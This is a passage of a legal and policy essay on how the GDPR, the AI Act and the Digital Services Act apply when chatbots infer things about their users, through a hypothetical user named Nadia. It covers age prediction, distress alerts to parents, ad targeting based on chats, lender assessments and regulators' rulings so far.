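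Suppose Nadia, who is 36, uses the chatbot every afternoon to help her son with his schoolwork, and the system moves her to the teenage version. She can restore her account by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, which deletes the files within seven days. OpenAI receives only her date of birth or an age estimate, and it stops predicting her age. For most adults this inconvenience probably falls well below the threshold in Article 22. It is more serious for someone who has no suitable document and does not want to send a selfie to an outside company, although that person can object by email.

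Annex III does not list age estimation from topics and usage. The selfie check comes closer, because the annex covers AI that uses biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. But the preamble links that entry to the characteristics in Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include age, so the selfie check is probably not covered either. To avoid an estimate based on her chats, though, Nadia has to accept this more intrusive check.

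OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress in the teenager. Detecting this distress involves evaluating the teenager's mental health, so it falls under Article 9 as well as the definition of profiling. OpenAI's policy cites the protection of vital interests as the ground for these alerts, but under Article 9 that ground applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting.

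An alert may save a life, but it may also do harm, for instance if a boy is distressed about his parents' reaction to his sexuality, so it could count as a significant decision. Article 22 would not apply if a trained person read the conversation first and had the authority to stop the alert. Annex III covers emotion recognition, which the AI Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. A classifier that analyses typed messages is therefore outside the list, but one that analyses the tone of a voice chat may be covered.

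### Advertising based on chats

Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) considered whether the advertising industry would move into chatbots next. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, and in August it announced their extension to 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). By the end of that month, the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). They appear only on the Free and Go plans.

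Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but do not see conversations or memories. The adverts also do not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use conversations with its chatbot to choose adverts and posts. The table shows the companies' accounts of their practices in late 2026.

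| Service | What can influence adverts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, where personalisation is available | Current chat, and with personalisation on, past chats, memory and earlier responses to adverts | No adverts near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or for accounts identified as belonging to minors |
| ChatGPT in the EEA and Switzerland | Current chat and basic details such as location and device | The same limits, and consent before personalisation begins |
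| Meta AI, in most regions since 16 December 2025 | Conversations with the chatbot | Does not use chats about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation, ethnicity or union membership for adverts |
| Google's Gemini apps | Nothing from chats | Google promises clear notice if this changes |

Meta's initial rollout did not include the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to the marketing agency NuTech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2026). Meta wrote in 2025 that it hoped to offer the feature everywhere soon.

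Choosing adverts for a person based on their past chats is plainly profiling. Meta gives the example of someone who talks to its chatbot about hiking and later sees adverts for hiking boots, because Meta has learned that they are interested in hiking. ChatGPT keeps a list of topics for each user who has personalised adverts, which the user can view or delete. OpenAI may also select adverts using information from advertisers about a user's purchases.

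The adverts that Nadia sees in Vienna are a harder case. OpenAI asks for consent to personalised adverts, but relies on legitimate interests for "generic" ones, which use only the current chat and some basic information. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out that this is OpenAI's own view of the law and that no authority has approved it. Matching an advert to a topic normally doesn't require evaluating anyone, just as a supermarket can display charcoal beside the sausages without knowing anything about its customers.

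However, a conversation can reveal much more than a shelf of sausages. OpenAI told European marketers that people tell ChatGPT "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". Its advert system also takes into account the intent behind a conversation. If it shows Nadia an advert for a high-interest loan while she writes to her bank, it may be responding to the word "loan" or to the fact that she is unemployed and needs money. If it is responding to her unemployment and need for money, it has evaluated her economic situation, even without using any past chats. On the Working Party's reading, repeated adverts of this kind could even count as a significant decision.

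The limits on sensitive topics protect Nadia unevenly. Meta's promise covers her religion but not her unemployment. OpenAI says it shows no adverts near topics such as health and politics, but does not include religion in its examples. Its example of a relevant advert is a grocery delivery service shown to someone looking for recipes. An advert for halal meat beside her Ramadan recipes would fit that pattern, and OpenAI would then be using data that probably reveals a religious belief.

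The Digital Services Act bans adverts that use profiling based on special category data, but only on online platforms, which it treats separately from search engines. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine therefore does not automatically bring it under the ban, though Article 9 of the GDPR still applies.

Job adverts are the exception under the AI Act, because Annex III lists AI systems that place targeted job advertisements. If OpenAI or Meta built a tool to show vacancies to users who mention losing their jobs, it would be high-risk, and it could not use the Article 6(3) exemption because it profiles people. A general advertising system that carries a few vacancies is less clearly covered, since the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

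### When a lender or employer has the chatbot assess her

Suppose Nadia sends the letter, and a loan officer pastes it into a chatbot and asks how reliable she seems. The aim is now plainly to evaluate her, and refusing the loan would significantly affect her. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the chatbot's rating could itself count as the automated decision under Article 22 if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the officer makes the final decision.

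Annex III of the AI Act covers both lending and hiring assessments, but the maker of a general chatbot may never have intended it for either. Article 25 makes an organisation responsible as the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A bank that set up a general chatbot to rate applicants would take on the provider's duties from December 2027. An individual officer experimenting with a chatbot may not know that these rules exist.

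The rating might also be poor evidence. If a chatbot wrote much of Nadia's letter, the careful wording reveals little about her education or reliability. The bank would do better to ask for her payment records.

### What regulators have decided so far

No European court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether a company profiles its users when a language model infers what they are like. The European Data Protection Board came closest to the subject in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024), the opinion considered when an AI model is anonymous, whether companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and use one, and the consequences of training one unlawfully.

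The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models expressly left out profiling, automated decisions and special category data, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains. The Irish authority had requested the opinion and its questions determined the scope, so the omission doesn't show that the board thinks chatbots do not profile people. In *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, Jambert and De Cicco (2025), who work for the board's secretariat, write that such opinions are due within eight weeks, or fourteen for complex questions.

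The board also set up a task force on ChatGPT, whose May 2024 report mainly concerned the collection of training data, fairness, transparency and accuracy. The task force held that a company cannot shift its legal responsibility to users through terms and conditions that make them answerable for what they type. So OpenAI could not defend a note about Nadia's religion by saying that she should not have mentioned Ramadan.

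National authorities have also concentrated on other problems. *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025) describes Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, its later finding that OpenAI had violated the GDPR, an investigation in Poland, and requests for information in Germany. The campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024 that ChatGPT had given false information about a person, and that OpenAI had neither corrected it nor answered a request about the data it held. Nadia's case differs from that complaint because it concerns what the service concludes about its own user rather than what a chatbot tells others about someone.

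Barberá and Popa-Fabre name profiling among the privacy risks of language models. They recommend assessing the model separately from the service around it, because each creates different risks. This suits Nadia's case, since her stored notes, age estimate and adverts all come from parts of the service that a company adds to the language model. The Council of Europe committee that oversees its data protection convention endorsed the report in June 2025, but the report gives the writers' own opinions and does not interpret the GDPR's definition of profiling on behalf of regulators.

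### What each view implies for Nadia

The German judges who developed the dignity argument feared a complete catalogue of a person. A representation that vanishes after each answer and a short list of notes are both far from that. A long chat history is much closer, especially if the company combines it with other records. Google, for example, can add search and YouTube history with the user's permission. Someone who uses a chatbot for work, illness and family quarrels over several years leaves enough material for the nearly complete personality profile that the court described in 1983. The German cases concerned the state, whereas people choose to use a chatbot, but many probably do not realise how much their messages reveal in combination.

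Being able to read and delete notes restores some of the control that the census judges valued. Age prediction gives Nadia less control, because it can override the date of birth she gave when she opened her account. The system then relies on a pattern in her behaviour instead, until she proves her age with a document or a picture of her face. A supporter of the dignity argument would object to this even though the result has little effect on her.

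The equality argument, by contrast, applies most strongly to the passing representation and the lender's assessment. A model's guesses about Nadia come from the way other people write, just as Ana's 12% came from other borrowers. Clues to race or age changed the film recommendations that Yan and colleagues studied. If a mention of Ramadan similarly changed the loans the model suggested, Nadia would have grounds for complaint even without a stored note or formal decision.

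EU equality directives cover ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, but religion only in employment. She could therefore challenge an employer whose chatbot classified her as a Muslim. To challenge a lender, she would have to show that the software treated her religion as a sign of ethnic origin, or rely on national law. Neither claim depends on whether the processing counts as profiling.

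If inference itself intrudes on privacy, the company can more easily defend using what Nadia told it than what it inferred. She mentioned her unemployment because she wanted advice that took it into account. She may not have meant to reveal her religion or her income, and Rumbold and Wilson would say that she keeps a right to privacy over both. But if the company stores nothing, there is little for anyone to steal or misuse, so the weaker version of the argument hardly applies to a temporary representation. It applies to stored notes, and much more to advertising. The ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues questioned also distinguished between improving their conversations and targeting adverts.

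Sceptics would stop asking whether Nadia has been profiled. Schauer could say that a chatbot that didn't generalise about people in her position would be useless to her. Solove would start with the lender's rating, because a mistake there could lose her the loan, and then consider adverts for expensive credit. He would consider a guess about her taste in films last, whatever the company intended.

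A rule based on harm would also cover bad advice that involves no evaluation, such as when the chatbot misstates the bank's deadline and Nadia applies too late. But harm from a temporary representation is hard to detect, because Nadia sees only one answer. Regulators could look for it by sending a chatbot pairs of conversations that differ only in such clues and comparing the loan advice, as Yan and colleagues did with films.
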